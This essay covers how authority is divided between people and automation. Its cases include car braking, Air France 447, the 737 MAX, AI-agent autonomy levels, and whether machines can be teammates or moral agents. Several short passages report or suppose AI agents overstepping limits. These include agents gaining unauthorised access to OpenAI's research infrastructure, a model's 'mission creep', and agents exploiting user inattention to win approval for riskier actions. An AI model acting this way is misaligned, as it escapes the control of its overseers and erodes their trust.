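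The computer may also detect danger where there is none. A false warning annoys the driver and makes the next warning less credible, but braking for no reason may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan did not weigh these harms against the crashes prevented. An example with invented figures shows how to make that comparison.

Suppose there are 100,000 moments when a driver is close behind another car and not braking. In 100 of them, the car ahead is braking hard and the driver has not noticed. The computer detects 95 per cent of these dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the safe moments, or about 100 times. Of the drivers who hear a warning, 10 per cent ignore it and 20 per cent of the rest respond too late, so 72 per cent respond in time. Suppose also that a crash does 100 units of harm, needless braking 5 and a needless warning 0.1.

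With automatic braking, the 5 undetected dangers end in crashes that cost 500, and needless braking costs another 500, for a total of 1,000. With warnings, drivers avoid 68.4 crashes on average. The other 31.6 crashes cost 3,160 and needless warnings add 10, for a total of 3,170. Automatic braking is much better on these figures, but a change in any one of them can reverse the result.

| Case | Expected loss with warnings | Expected loss with automatic braking | Better |
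|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 3,170 | 1,000 | Braking |
| False alarms in 1% of safe moments | 3,260 | 5,495 | Warning |
| Drivers respond in time to 97% of warnings | 795 | 1,000 | Warning |
| Only 10 dangers in 100,000 moments | 326 | 550 | Warning |

For the general rule, let *p* be the share of moments that are dangerous, *d* the computer's detection rate, *r* the share of warnings that drivers respond to in time, and *f* the rate of false alarms. If *C*, *B* and *W* are the costs of a crash, a needless braking and a needless warning, automatic braking is better when

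*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (*B* − *W*).

The left side is the harm from crashes that braking would prevent and a warning would not. The right side is the extra harm from false alarms. With the other figures as in the first row, braking is better as long as the computer raises a false alarm in fewer than about 1 in 184 safe moments. If the false alarm rate is held at 0.1 per cent, braking is better unless drivers respond in time to more than about 95 per cent of warnings.

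The calculation assumes these rates are fixed, but people adapt. Drivers who trust the brakes may watch the road less, which creates more dangerous moments, and drivers who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. The calculation also counts a crash the machine causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent, even though the crash it causes may injure the driver behind, who never chose the system. Finally, it gives no weight to a person's interest in making the decision.

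A designer can reduce false alarms by making the computer wait as long as possible before deciding. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this makes warnings less useful, because the driver has less time to respond. The delay does much less harm to automatic braking, because the computer reacts almost at once.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, uses this difference. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It acts only at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control, but the pilot can override it. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out in tight turns. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so *r* is zero,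 and the late intervention keeps *f* low.

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second, harder case, a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't seen a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder, or ignore the driver's steering. The last option prevents the most collisions. But the computer has to infer the driver's intention from signs such as glances at the mirror, so it may be wrong about the driver as well as the traffic. If it is wrong about the traffic and ignores the steering, it stops the driver from making a safe manoeuvre.

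Toshiyuki Inagaki and two colleagues had tested both cases in a driving simulator whose computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept a car that ignored their steering, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They recommend the stiffer wheel as a compromise because it lets the driver take back authority.

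### Air France 447: the automation hands back control

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

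The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, less than a minute after the autopilot had disconnected. At one point the other co-pilot took control, and the first took it back almost at once without saying so. Each pilot in an Airbus steers with a small stick at his side, and the two sticks do not move together, so neither man could feel what the other was doing. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

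A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured airspeed had become so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again, which made the correct action seem like a mistake.

French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. In 1983, Bainbridge had described this problem, in which a person out of practice takes over when conditions are already abnormal.

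The pilots knew they had control because an alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but the design included no check that they were ready for it. An airliner cannot pull over until the crew is ready, as a car can for its driver. But the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a known pitch and thrust, neither of which depends on a speed reading. Engineers could have had the computers do this briefly while the crew worked out what had failed.

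### The 737 MAX: the automation acts against the crew

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs whose crews were trying to counteract software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous 737, which was the basis for the MAX's certification.

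MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The captain could counter it with a switch on his control wheel, but MCAS started again a few seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less firmly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

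The pilots' manual and training did not describe MCAS. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the movement of the tail as a familiar kind of fault and quickly cut power to the motor. The day before, a different crew on the same aircraft had cut the power after several minutes of confusion and landed safely. The fault was survivable, but one crew's success doesn't show that Boeing could count on every crew to do the same while several alarms were sounding.

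By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the tail motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail with the manual wheel. They then appear to have restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed.

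The table applies the four terms to the decisive moments, with information listed separately, although the HAVEit engineers would include it in ability.

| | Air France 447, after the autopilot disconnected | 737 MAX, while MCAS was moving the tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | The computers had no reliable airspeed. The pilots had the means to fly level but had not practised it at that height. | MCAS could not tell a false reading from a true one. The pilots could stop it if they recognised the fault soon enough. |
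| **Authority** | The computers could hand back control unasked. The pilots then had full authority. | MCAS could act unasked, repeatedly. The pilots could counter it or cut its power. |
| **Control** | The pilots alone | The pilots and MCAS together, in opposite directions |
| **Information** | Valid speeds returned within about a minute, but the stall warning was misleading. | Boeing knew what MCAS did. The Lion Air pilots did not know that it existed, and the Ethiopian pilots had only recent written guidance. |

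The Lion Air captain formally had more authority than MCAS, since he could switch it off, but he could not use that authority without knowing what he was fighting. MCAS also shows why a soft limit, one that people can override, must not return right after they override it. A driver who pushes through a stiff steering wheel does not have to do it again, whereas a pilot who overrode MCAS had to repeat the override within seconds.

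An aircraft that acts without its crew's approval can still show them what it has done. The MD-11, an airliner from the era of the first computerised cockpits, could automatically shut off the pumps of a leaking hydraulic system. It then showed the pilots a diagram of the fault, the action taken and the consequences for the rest of the flight. This was not foolproof, because a broken sensor could produce the same display as a real leak.

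In the title of *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed "inappropriate feedback and interaction" instead of "overautomation". Both accidents fit that diagnosis, but better feedback on the 737 MAX would not have excused giving so much authority to software that depended on one sensor.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the MAX crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS. That accurately describes the last few minutes of each flight, but it does not explain why the crews could not overcome them. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming operators simply because they had full formal authority, when they had almost no time to act. An operator who takes such blame is sometimes called a moral crumple zone.

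### Responsible for a decision the machine has made

Pilots may have only seconds to use their authority. Doctors and loan officers may have hours, but their authority can be just as hard to use, because overruling the machine is allowed but too risky. Woods described this as a double bind of responsibility and authority.

Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the computer's recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, her manager will barely blame her, which we can count as a penalty of 1. If she overrides it and it was right, she takes all the blame, a penalty of 10. Following the computer has an expected penalty of 0.6, and overriding it has an expected penalty of 4. She would need to be more than about 91 per cent sure that the computer was wrong before overriding it was worth the risk. She will therefore follow advice that she believes is probably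 wrong, and her employer may still record every decision as hers.

Woods noted that users can also escape the problem in the opposite way, by finding reasons to distrust the machine and always rejecting it. He contrasted both reactions with a doctor referring a patient to a specialist, who usually takes over both the authority and the responsibility. A computer can take over the decisions, but the user remains responsible for them. Woods cited earlier studies of simpler decision aids and of an automated steel mill to show that the problem was not limited to artificial intelligence.

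Some users try to escape the double bind by working out their own answer first and comparing it with the machine's. This at least keeps them in practice. But Woods objected that the user then merely duplicates the machine's work and still faces the double bind if the two answers differ.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system, a program built from rules, to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program decided which tests to make, and the technicians' official job was to carry them out and type in the results. But in practice, some faults lay outside the program's competence, some of its instructions were incomplete, and small errors along the way could misdirect it. To recover, the technicians needed substantial knowledge of the device and had to take an active part in the diagnosis.

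A language model would handle vague instructions better than that program did, so the details may not carry over. The broader finding, that the formal division of labour misdescribed the work, is more likely to hold. The technicians' official role was to collect data for the expert program. When the program went off track, they had to supply the expertise themselves, and a passive technician would have had little idea where the diagnosis had gone wrong.

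Woods's remedy was to reverse the roles, so that the person proposes a plan and the machine criticises it, for example by pointing out a side effect or a missing precondition. The person with authority and responsibility then also makes the decision, and practises their skills in doing so. But this may reduce accuracy where the machine makes better decisions, given how often people spoiled good answers in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments.

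### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

People who direct AI agents now face the same questions about who may decide, interrupt and take over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | The agent takes no action unless the user asks for it or approves it |
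| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, and each does part of the work | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | The user can approve or refuse |
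| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | The user can read its logs and switch it off |

An agent helping to prepare a report on the economic effects of generative AI would work differently at different levels. At level 2, the user might analyse the data while the agent summarises the literature. At level 3, the agent asks what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it chooses a format and only asks the user to confirm.

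Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, they can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they say depends largely on the tools an agent has. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency.

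The double bind is most likely at Level 4. The approver has authority over the consequential steps but has not followed the work leading up to them and may be unable to judge them. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about agents that might exploit a user's inattention to win approval for riskier actions. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own once a user has clicked "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

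The more agents people run, the less attention each request gets. Some of OpenAI's researchers run sixteen or more at once. If sixteen agents each asked for approval every ten minutes, their user would receive 96 requests an hour and have less than 40 seconds for each, even if they did no other work. The OpenAI figures measure how much researchers delegate, but not how carefully they answer agents' requests. To find out, a company could insert harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many its staff approve.

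### Do the new levels escape the old objections?

The five levels follow the tradition of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and organisations have begun to use them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them to sort companies' internal agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. Other scales differ enough to cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" that acts only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word for the user when the agent leads.

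The scheme avoids two of the objections that Bradshaw and colleagues raised against levels of autonomy in 2013. It does not treat a higher level as an advance, whereas Morris and colleagues link higher autonomy to greater capability. It also does not treat autonomy as a component that an agent keeps wherever it operates. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to particular tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed.

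The scheme is more open to the objection that a single level cannot describe a whole mission. An agent that books a business trip might search for flights with its user as an observer, choose the hotel with the user as a consultant and pay with the user as an approver. Its certificate would list the highest of these levels, observer, which is little help in judging how it handles the payment, probably the step the employer cares about most. Assigning a level to each function would fix this but make the certificate longer.

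The roles also describe what users may do, but not whether they have the information and time to do it. One level 4 agent might explain what it is about to do and what could go wrong, while another shows only a button. They can differ as much as the MD-11's hydraulic diagram and MCAS, which acted without informing pilots. A risk classification based only on level would treat both agents the same.

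Feng and colleagues' proposed way of measuring the level raises another difficulty. They suggest running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding more and more help from a user until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But one agent may need help because it is not competent to continue, and another because its developers told it to stop and ask. The test could give both the same level, which undermines the scheme's aim of separating autonomy from capability. If the developers installed a better model, the first agent might stop asking for help, while the second would keep asking for as long as it followed its instructions.

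## Is a machine in a team a tool, a teammate or a moral agent?

Feng and colleagues took the names of their user roles, such as collaborator and consultant, from human workplaces. Many researchers go further and call the machine itself a teammate, while others insist that it is a tool. The choice of word can affect how designers build a machine, how far its users trust it and whom people expect to answer for its mistakes. Calling a machine a "teammate" also makes it easy to think of it as an "agent", and then as the kind of agent that can deserve blame.

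### What researchers call a human-AI team

Hughes and Habli looked for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in their titles or keywords. Of the 252 papers that passed their first checks, 111 used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, and gave no further details of the arrangement. From the rest, they took 54 experiments, reported in 53 papers, and classified them with a scheme psychologists had devised for human teams, which covers how the members depend on one another, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how information flows. Experiments that matched on all four formed a group, and the five largest groups contain 42 of the 54.

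| Kind of team | Experiments | How the members work together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI advises one person, who then decides | Identifying objects and dog breeds in pictures |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together and share the lead | A human pilot and photographer record targets while an AI navigates |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person directs one AI, and they go back and forth because neither can do the whole job | Preparing orders in a cooking game where each controls different steps |
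| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | Scoring goals in a ball game played with cars |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

A lesson about sharing the lead in the ball game will be of little use to someone designing an assistant for a person who makes every decision. The classification is rough, since a single author did the coding and the search missed papers that used related labels, such as "human-autonomy teaming". But a quiz panel and a picture classifier are clearly different arrangements.

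Existing definitions do not make clear which of these arrangements are teams. Hughes and Habli quote one, from a review of the field, under which AI systems must act "as team members" with "unique and complementary capabilities" and work interdependently with people towards a common goal. Requiring an AI to act as a team member is circular, because someone who does not know what separates a teammate from a tool cannot tell when an AI meets the requirement. Requiring unique capabilities would exclude the last two groups in the table, in which team members could all do one another's jobs. In the largest group, the person could do the whole task alone and makes the final decision, so Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why the AI is more than a tool. These three groups contain 25 of the 54 experiments.

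### Does mutual dependence make a teammate?

Many researchers treat interdependence as the mark of a team, for a good practical reason. A carpenter can learn once what a hammer does and then stop thinking about it. But in one of the experiments that Hughes and Habli classified, an AI flies a drone in search of hostages while a person watches, takes over the flying when necessary and carries out the rescue. Each has to act according to what the other has just done. A designer who treats the drone as a tool may provide good controls but forget the signals that let both parties follow and redirect each other, which Klein and colleagues considered essential to joint activity.

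But even a calculator passes a loose version of this test. Someone doing their accounts needs the calculator's result before taking the next step, and the calculator can't produce another result until they enter the next figure. Hughes and Habli point out that a generous reader could find interdependence in an automatic light too. We could require each party to keep adjusting to the other as the work goes on. That excludes the calculator and includes the drone, but it also includes a horse and, to some extent, an autopilot. Interdependence of this sort comes in degrees. A designer can use it to decide how much coordination to support, but it doesn't show whether the machine has intentions or duties.

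Some have suggested that perceiving an AI as a teammate is enough to make it one, but people can see a machine this way even when it lacks most of what a teammate needs. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) found that those told they were interdependent with a computer came to see themselves as part of a team with it. Computers at the time could do very little of what Klein and colleagues require of a team member.

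### Objections to "teammate"

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson reject the word "collaboration" for what people do with AI systems. According to CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a University of Bonn page about their paper, they hold that collaborators must have similar status or at least behave as if they did. They call machines heteronomous, meaning that others set their ends. A machine may work out how to reach a goal, but at least one person always chose that goal, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. Employers will probably own most workers' AI "co-workers", so they see AI at work mainly as an extension of capital rather than labour.

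The point about ownership is strong. Someone who complains about the boss to a human colleague can expect a little loyalty, but a program may be the boss's property. The claim about status is weaker, since a parent can bake with a four-year-old and a surgeon can work with a student nurse, though neither pair is close to equal. Employees also pursue ends that other people set, but unlike the machine, they accepted the job and can refuse or resign. That difference is probably the better basis for calling the machine heteronomous.

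It has also become harder to say that people always choose the ends. In July 2026, agents gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's research infrastructure, which their developers had not wanted. We can call the intrusion a means to a goal that people had set, but if we describe any step an agent takes that way, we can no longer learn much about who directed the work from the claim that people choose the ends.

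Research on human teams raises a different objection. Good teammates have a shared understanding of the task and a sense of themselves. A robot lacks both in anything like their human form, so people may find it untrustworthy and reject it. Some soldiers, however, have become attached to their robots. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes when he brought in a broken robot called Scooby-Doo for repair, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that excessive attachment can be as much of a problem as rejection.

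Designers can pursue many of the same aims without settling the dispute. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a framework for human-centred AI that aims at safe, reliable and trustworthy interaction. A tool such as a power saw could have all these qualities. Some writers also use the language of teams in a sense that people who regard machines as tools could accept. Bieber and Unruh (2025), for example, define "artificial colleagues" functionally, as AI systems that make plans, act in a workplace and interact with workers, and their examples include robots that fetch parcels in warehouses.

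### Weaker kinds of partnership

Since "teammate" can mean so many things, it may help to use several words instead. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) distinguish three kinds of interaction by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people anticipated everything the machine might do. In coordination, the parties take account of each other but pursue their own goals, as a driverless car and a pedestrian do at a crossing. In collaboration, they share a goal that a person has set, and the machine does only what its programmers planned for. The computer that took nuts off bolts in the 1970s would be an example. In cooperation, they also share a goal, but the machine may find ways of reaching it that nobody anticipated, as an AI agent does when it works on a research problem.

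Schmidt and Loidolt accept collaboration and cooperation as weak forms of partnership, but they reserve the term "social partnership" for something closer to what people have with one another. They explain the difference through betrayal. Partners expect not to be treated merely as a means in everything the other does, and a partner who disappoints that expectation betrays them. A tool such as a hammer cannot be betrayed in this way. A social partner must therefore be what Immanuel Kant called an end in itself, someone who matters apart from their usefulness. Children and working animals can meet this condition without being able to reason about moral principles.

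On this view, autonomy is not enough to make a machine a partner, since a badger is autonomous but is not anyone's partner. Seeming like a partner to the person using it is not enough either. Schmidt and Loidolt would not call a machine a partner until someone explains how it could be an end in itself. The question then becomes whether a machine matters for its own sake rather than what it can do, and that is at least as hard to answer.

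In *The AI-Stance*, Anna Strasser and Michael Wilby look for a middle position by lowering the requirements only for the machine. They begin by rejecting two theories that would rule machines out as agents. Donald Davidson held that to intend anything, an agent needs a large, coherent web of beliefs. Someone who intends to pour coffee must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and so on. But infants and animals seem to act jointly with others without such a web, and children appear to acquire one gradually. John Searle held that mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply that biology may be only one way of producing agency. This reply allows for machine agency but doesn't show that any machine has it.

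They propose a minimal kind of joint action in which the person meets the usual conditions and the machine meets easier ones. In *From tools to social agents*, Strasser also argues for minimal conditions for artificial partners, and Strasser (2024) calls such joint actions asymmetric and "quasi-social".

Part of the case for this middle position is out of date. Strasser and Wilby wrote that it makes sense to explain a machine's behaviour by its beliefs and desires only in the domain its engineers designed it for. That was fair for a chess program, but a single language model now works across many domains. Their moral point has held up better. We may predict what a computer will do by asking what it is trying to achieve, and still find it senseless to blame it for breaking down during an important task.

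### People as handlers

Wood also places machines between tools and people. He is mainly concerned with AI in war, where soldiers may have to rely on systems they cannot fully understand or predict. Some writers have compared these systems to child soldiers. He thinks this comparison exaggerates how unpredictable the systems are and brings in irrelevant moral horrors. Others speak of "centaurs", half human and half machine. He finds that comparison useful but objects that it treats the machine as an extension of the person and so obscures what the machine does by itself. He prefers to compare the machine to a trained dog and the person to its handler.

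A handler doesn't know how the dog's brain works, but knows from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. Training matters as well as natural ability. A hunting retriever told to fetch bolts towards the object, while a guide dog puts its owner's safety first. Wood concludes that an AI system's future users should take part in its training, try to trick or break it, and have a say in its repair and retraining. They should then know when they can safely "take off the leash", and they are responsible for what follows.

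Wood admits that the comparison between dogs and machines fails in several respects. Networked machines can spread an error across a fleet, which dogs cannot do. A handler has to watch for different signs, because machines fail through programming errors, bad data or electronic attack rather than fear or frenzy. It is unclear how a machine could be sincere, as a dog can. Armies also want soldiers to sacrifice a machine to save a person, and affection for the machine makes that harder. Wood suggests that soldiers get to know a program that technicians load into a vehicle only before a mission, so that losing the vehicle does not mean losing the partner. But the program may behave differently in an unfamiliar vehicle, for the reason Bradshaw and colleagues illustrated by imagining a thermostat moved to Antarctica.

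Software updates also cause problems for a method that relies on familiarity. A dog changes little from week to week, but a company can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, and what a user has learned about the old model may mislead them about the new one. Copying makes familiarity easier to gain, because someone who runs sixteen copies of one model can learn from all of them at once, while a dog handler has only one copy of each dog.

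Wood says that AI systems are not agents, "at least, not yet", but he wants handlers to see them as collaborators. Someone who thinks of an unpredictable machine as a hammer will be careless with it. This advice about attitude could be good even if the machine is not really a collaborator. However, the attitude that makes a handler careful may also make the handler fond of the machine, which is the risk Wood warns against.

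### An AI agent on Bratman's test

The American philosopher Michael Bratman offers a more exact test of whether two parties are acting together. In what he calls shared cooperative activity, each party intends that they do the thing together, and their plans mesh so that both can succeed. If you and I intend to paint a house together, but I plan to paint it all red and you plan to paint it all blue, our plans do not mesh. Each party must also know about the other's intentions and be ready to help the other do their part if necessary. Strasser and Wilby illustrate the need for a shared goal with two cooks making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint. The cooks' movements may fit together perfectly, but they are not truly collaborating.

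Suppose a researcher asks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find out why a program keeps crashing at night, while she rewrites another part of the same program. The table applies Bratman's conditions to the pair and describes what such an agent can do in favourable cases, not how often it does so.

| Condition | Met in behaviour | In dispute | Depends on a theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intend to fix the program together | The agent works towards a fix over many steps and tries another method if one fails | Whether it still has her goal if it starts changing things she did not ask about | Whether a system without feelings can intend anything |
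| Their plans mesh | It can show her its plan, avoid the files she is editing and revise the plan if she objects | Whether it keeps to the plan when she is not watching | Very little, if a plan is whatever guides the steps |
| Each would help the other | It can explain an error in her part if she asks | Whether it would notice that she was stuck and offer help | Whether helpfulness that comes from training is a commitment |
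| Each knows the other's intentions | It can report its steps and restate what she wants | Whether its report is accurate and whether she has read it | Whether keeping track of her goals amounts to knowing them |

Evidence can settle much of the third column. The blogger thezvi complains that this model is prone to "mission creep", which counts against it on the first two conditions. An engineer could check this by counting the changes the model makes outside its instructions. The researcher may also fail the test. If she starts the agent, ignores its questions and would never help it past an obstacle, she is not doing her share of the cooperation.

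Schmidt and Loidolt observe that robotics researchers usually adopt Bratman's approach because it defines a shared intention by its content, such as a goal and the steps towards it, which programmers can represent as information. Other philosophers think acting together requires more. Searle holds that people who act together have a distinct kind of intention, a "we-intention". Margaret Gilbert holds that they make a joint commitment, and others require emotional ties. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that all these accounts require consciousness, so a machine's "commitment" would only look like one from the outside.

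Their argument seems weakest against Gilbert's account, because a company can commit itself to a contract even though it has no feelings. But it does so through people who have feelings, and an AI agent might likewise be able to commit its owner without committing itself.

Meeting all of Bratman's conditions would not make a machine a moral agent, because none of them requires acting for moral reasons. Two burglars can meet them by intending to rob a house together, coordinating their plans and helping each other over the wall. The burglars are moral agents, but not because they meet the conditions.

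### Could the machine be a moral agent?

Floridi and Sanders compared artificial agents to dogs and thought that a machine could be accountable without being responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly even when they cannot work out which of its many makers was at fault. This would relieve the pressure to assign responsibility "at any cost", and so make people less tempted to blame someone who did not deserve it.

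Wood uses dogs for nearly the opposite purpose, to direct attention to the person holding the leash. The two ideas are compatible, since an owner can retrain a dog that has bitten a child and still owe the child's family an explanation. But calling the retraining "accountability" is a stretch. Deleting a faulty program is much like replacing faulty brakes after a crash, which fixes the fault but doesn't hold the brakes accountable.

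Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that treating computers as moral agents disconnects them from the people who make and use them. She argued that computers have intentionality, because their design directs them at some purpose, and she did not regard them as morally neutral. A program that removes posts from a website, for instance, reflects what its developers and their clients thought people should read. But she held that computers have no intentions of their own, because they have no mental states and no purpose that comes from freedom to act.

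This fits the website filter well. It is harder to apply to an agent that oversteps its instructions, because its action may not express anyone's intention. Johnson could reply that a jammed brake also does something nobody intended. But unlike a brake, an overstepping agent may pursue a goal in an organised way and adapt when something blocks it. That is good evidence of functional agency, but it isn't evidence of moral agency, since the agent may not have considered any moral reason for or against what it did.

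Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot cannot have the autonomy that moral agency requires, because engineers and programmers produce its capacities. One objection is that people do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. A defender could answer that a child grows up under many influences and can come to reject them, while a company can select a model's dispositions for its own purposes and retrain it if they turn out wrong. This difference is important but may be one of degree, because developers do not specify every disposition of a modern model and do not always get the ones they want. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also implies that two beings who thought and acted exactly alike could differ in moral agency because of their origins.

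Other philosophers set conditions that machines might one day meet. In 1997 Daniel Dennett suggested that people could hold a computer responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, which he thought computers of the time could not do. John Sullins proposed in 2006 that a robot is a moral agent if it acts without others directly controlling it, appears to act intentionally, and fills a role whose duties it seems to understand. His example was a robot that could do everything a human nurse does. A current language model can discuss a nurse's duties and comment on its own earlier answers, so it comes much closer to meeting these conditions than the machines of 2006 did.

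Critics doubt that such behaviour is enough. Carissa Véliz argues that computers without sentience would be "moral zombies", acting like moral agents without being moral agents. Others say that we cannot punish something that cannot suffer, or that a computer does not understand the moral words it processes. More capable AI is directly relevant to Sullins's conditions and perhaps to Dennett's. It is relevant to Véliz's argument only if capability is evidence of sentience, and it is hardly relevant to Hakli and Mäkelä's.

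Bryson defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". She accepts that people might be able to build machines with the relevant capacities, but sees no good reason to do it. This is a useful reminder that developers can choose what they build. But her definition makes moral agency too easy to create. A parliament could declare an airline's software responsible for the airline's accidents, but that would not make it fair to blame the software, and it might help the airline avoid blame.

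### Collaborators who are not moral agents

The frameworks for designing and studying teams can be used without settling this dispute. Coactive design, the user roles of Feng and colleagues, and the classification by Hughes and Habli all concern functional agency, and none requires that a machine can act for moral reasons.

Most authors who discuss moral agency deny that existing machines have it. Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people are held responsible for consequences. Strasser and Wilby say that current systems cannot have moral agency, and Wood assigns responsibility to the handler.

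We can call a machine a collaborator without treating it as a moral agent. A search-and-rescue dog works closely with its handler, and a four-year-old can help to bake a cake, but we do not hold either of them fully responsible for what happens. Conversely, Schmidt and Loidolt point out that we can respect an opponent in sport as a moral agent without being partners. The philosopher Sven Nyholm can therefore describe people as collaborating with automated systems while giving the people the leading role and the responsibility.

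Some kinds of teamwork seem to involve morality. When Alice agrees to let Bob follow her car home, he gains a claim on her, and she wrongs him if she deliberately leaves him behind. If teammates must be able to owe each other something, a machine that is not a moral agent cannot be a teammate in that sense. If an AI agent of this kind abandons its part of the job without telling its user, any claim she has must be against someone else, such as the company that built it or the employer who told her to rely on it.

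## Who is morally responsible for what a human-machine team does?

If a machine cannot owe anyone an explanation for the harm it does, the victims have to look for a person who owes them one. Several people are usually candidates, such as those who designed the machine, bought it, gave it its task or watched it work. Some philosophers argue that, with certain machines, all of these people will have a good excuse, so nobody can fairly be blamed. They call this a responsibility gap.

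### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how we treat ordinary products. We hold someone responsible if they burn down their house while using a candle in the normal way, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. A manufacturer who tells users what a product will do gives them control over it, and responsibility passes to them along with that control.

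Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that keeps adapting to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The building's manager can say that she never told it to neglect that floor. The argument runs as follows:

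1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. It is the operator if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it will do on a given occasion.
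4. Some of its behaviour therefore comes from the machine itself, and not from its designer or operator.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. So there are harms for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias largely assumes step 5. He adds that society cannot realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same jobs, so society will have to change its laws and moral practices.

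He does not think that someone must be to blame for every loss. He would blame nobody, and let society bear the cost, if a technician on Earth steered a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

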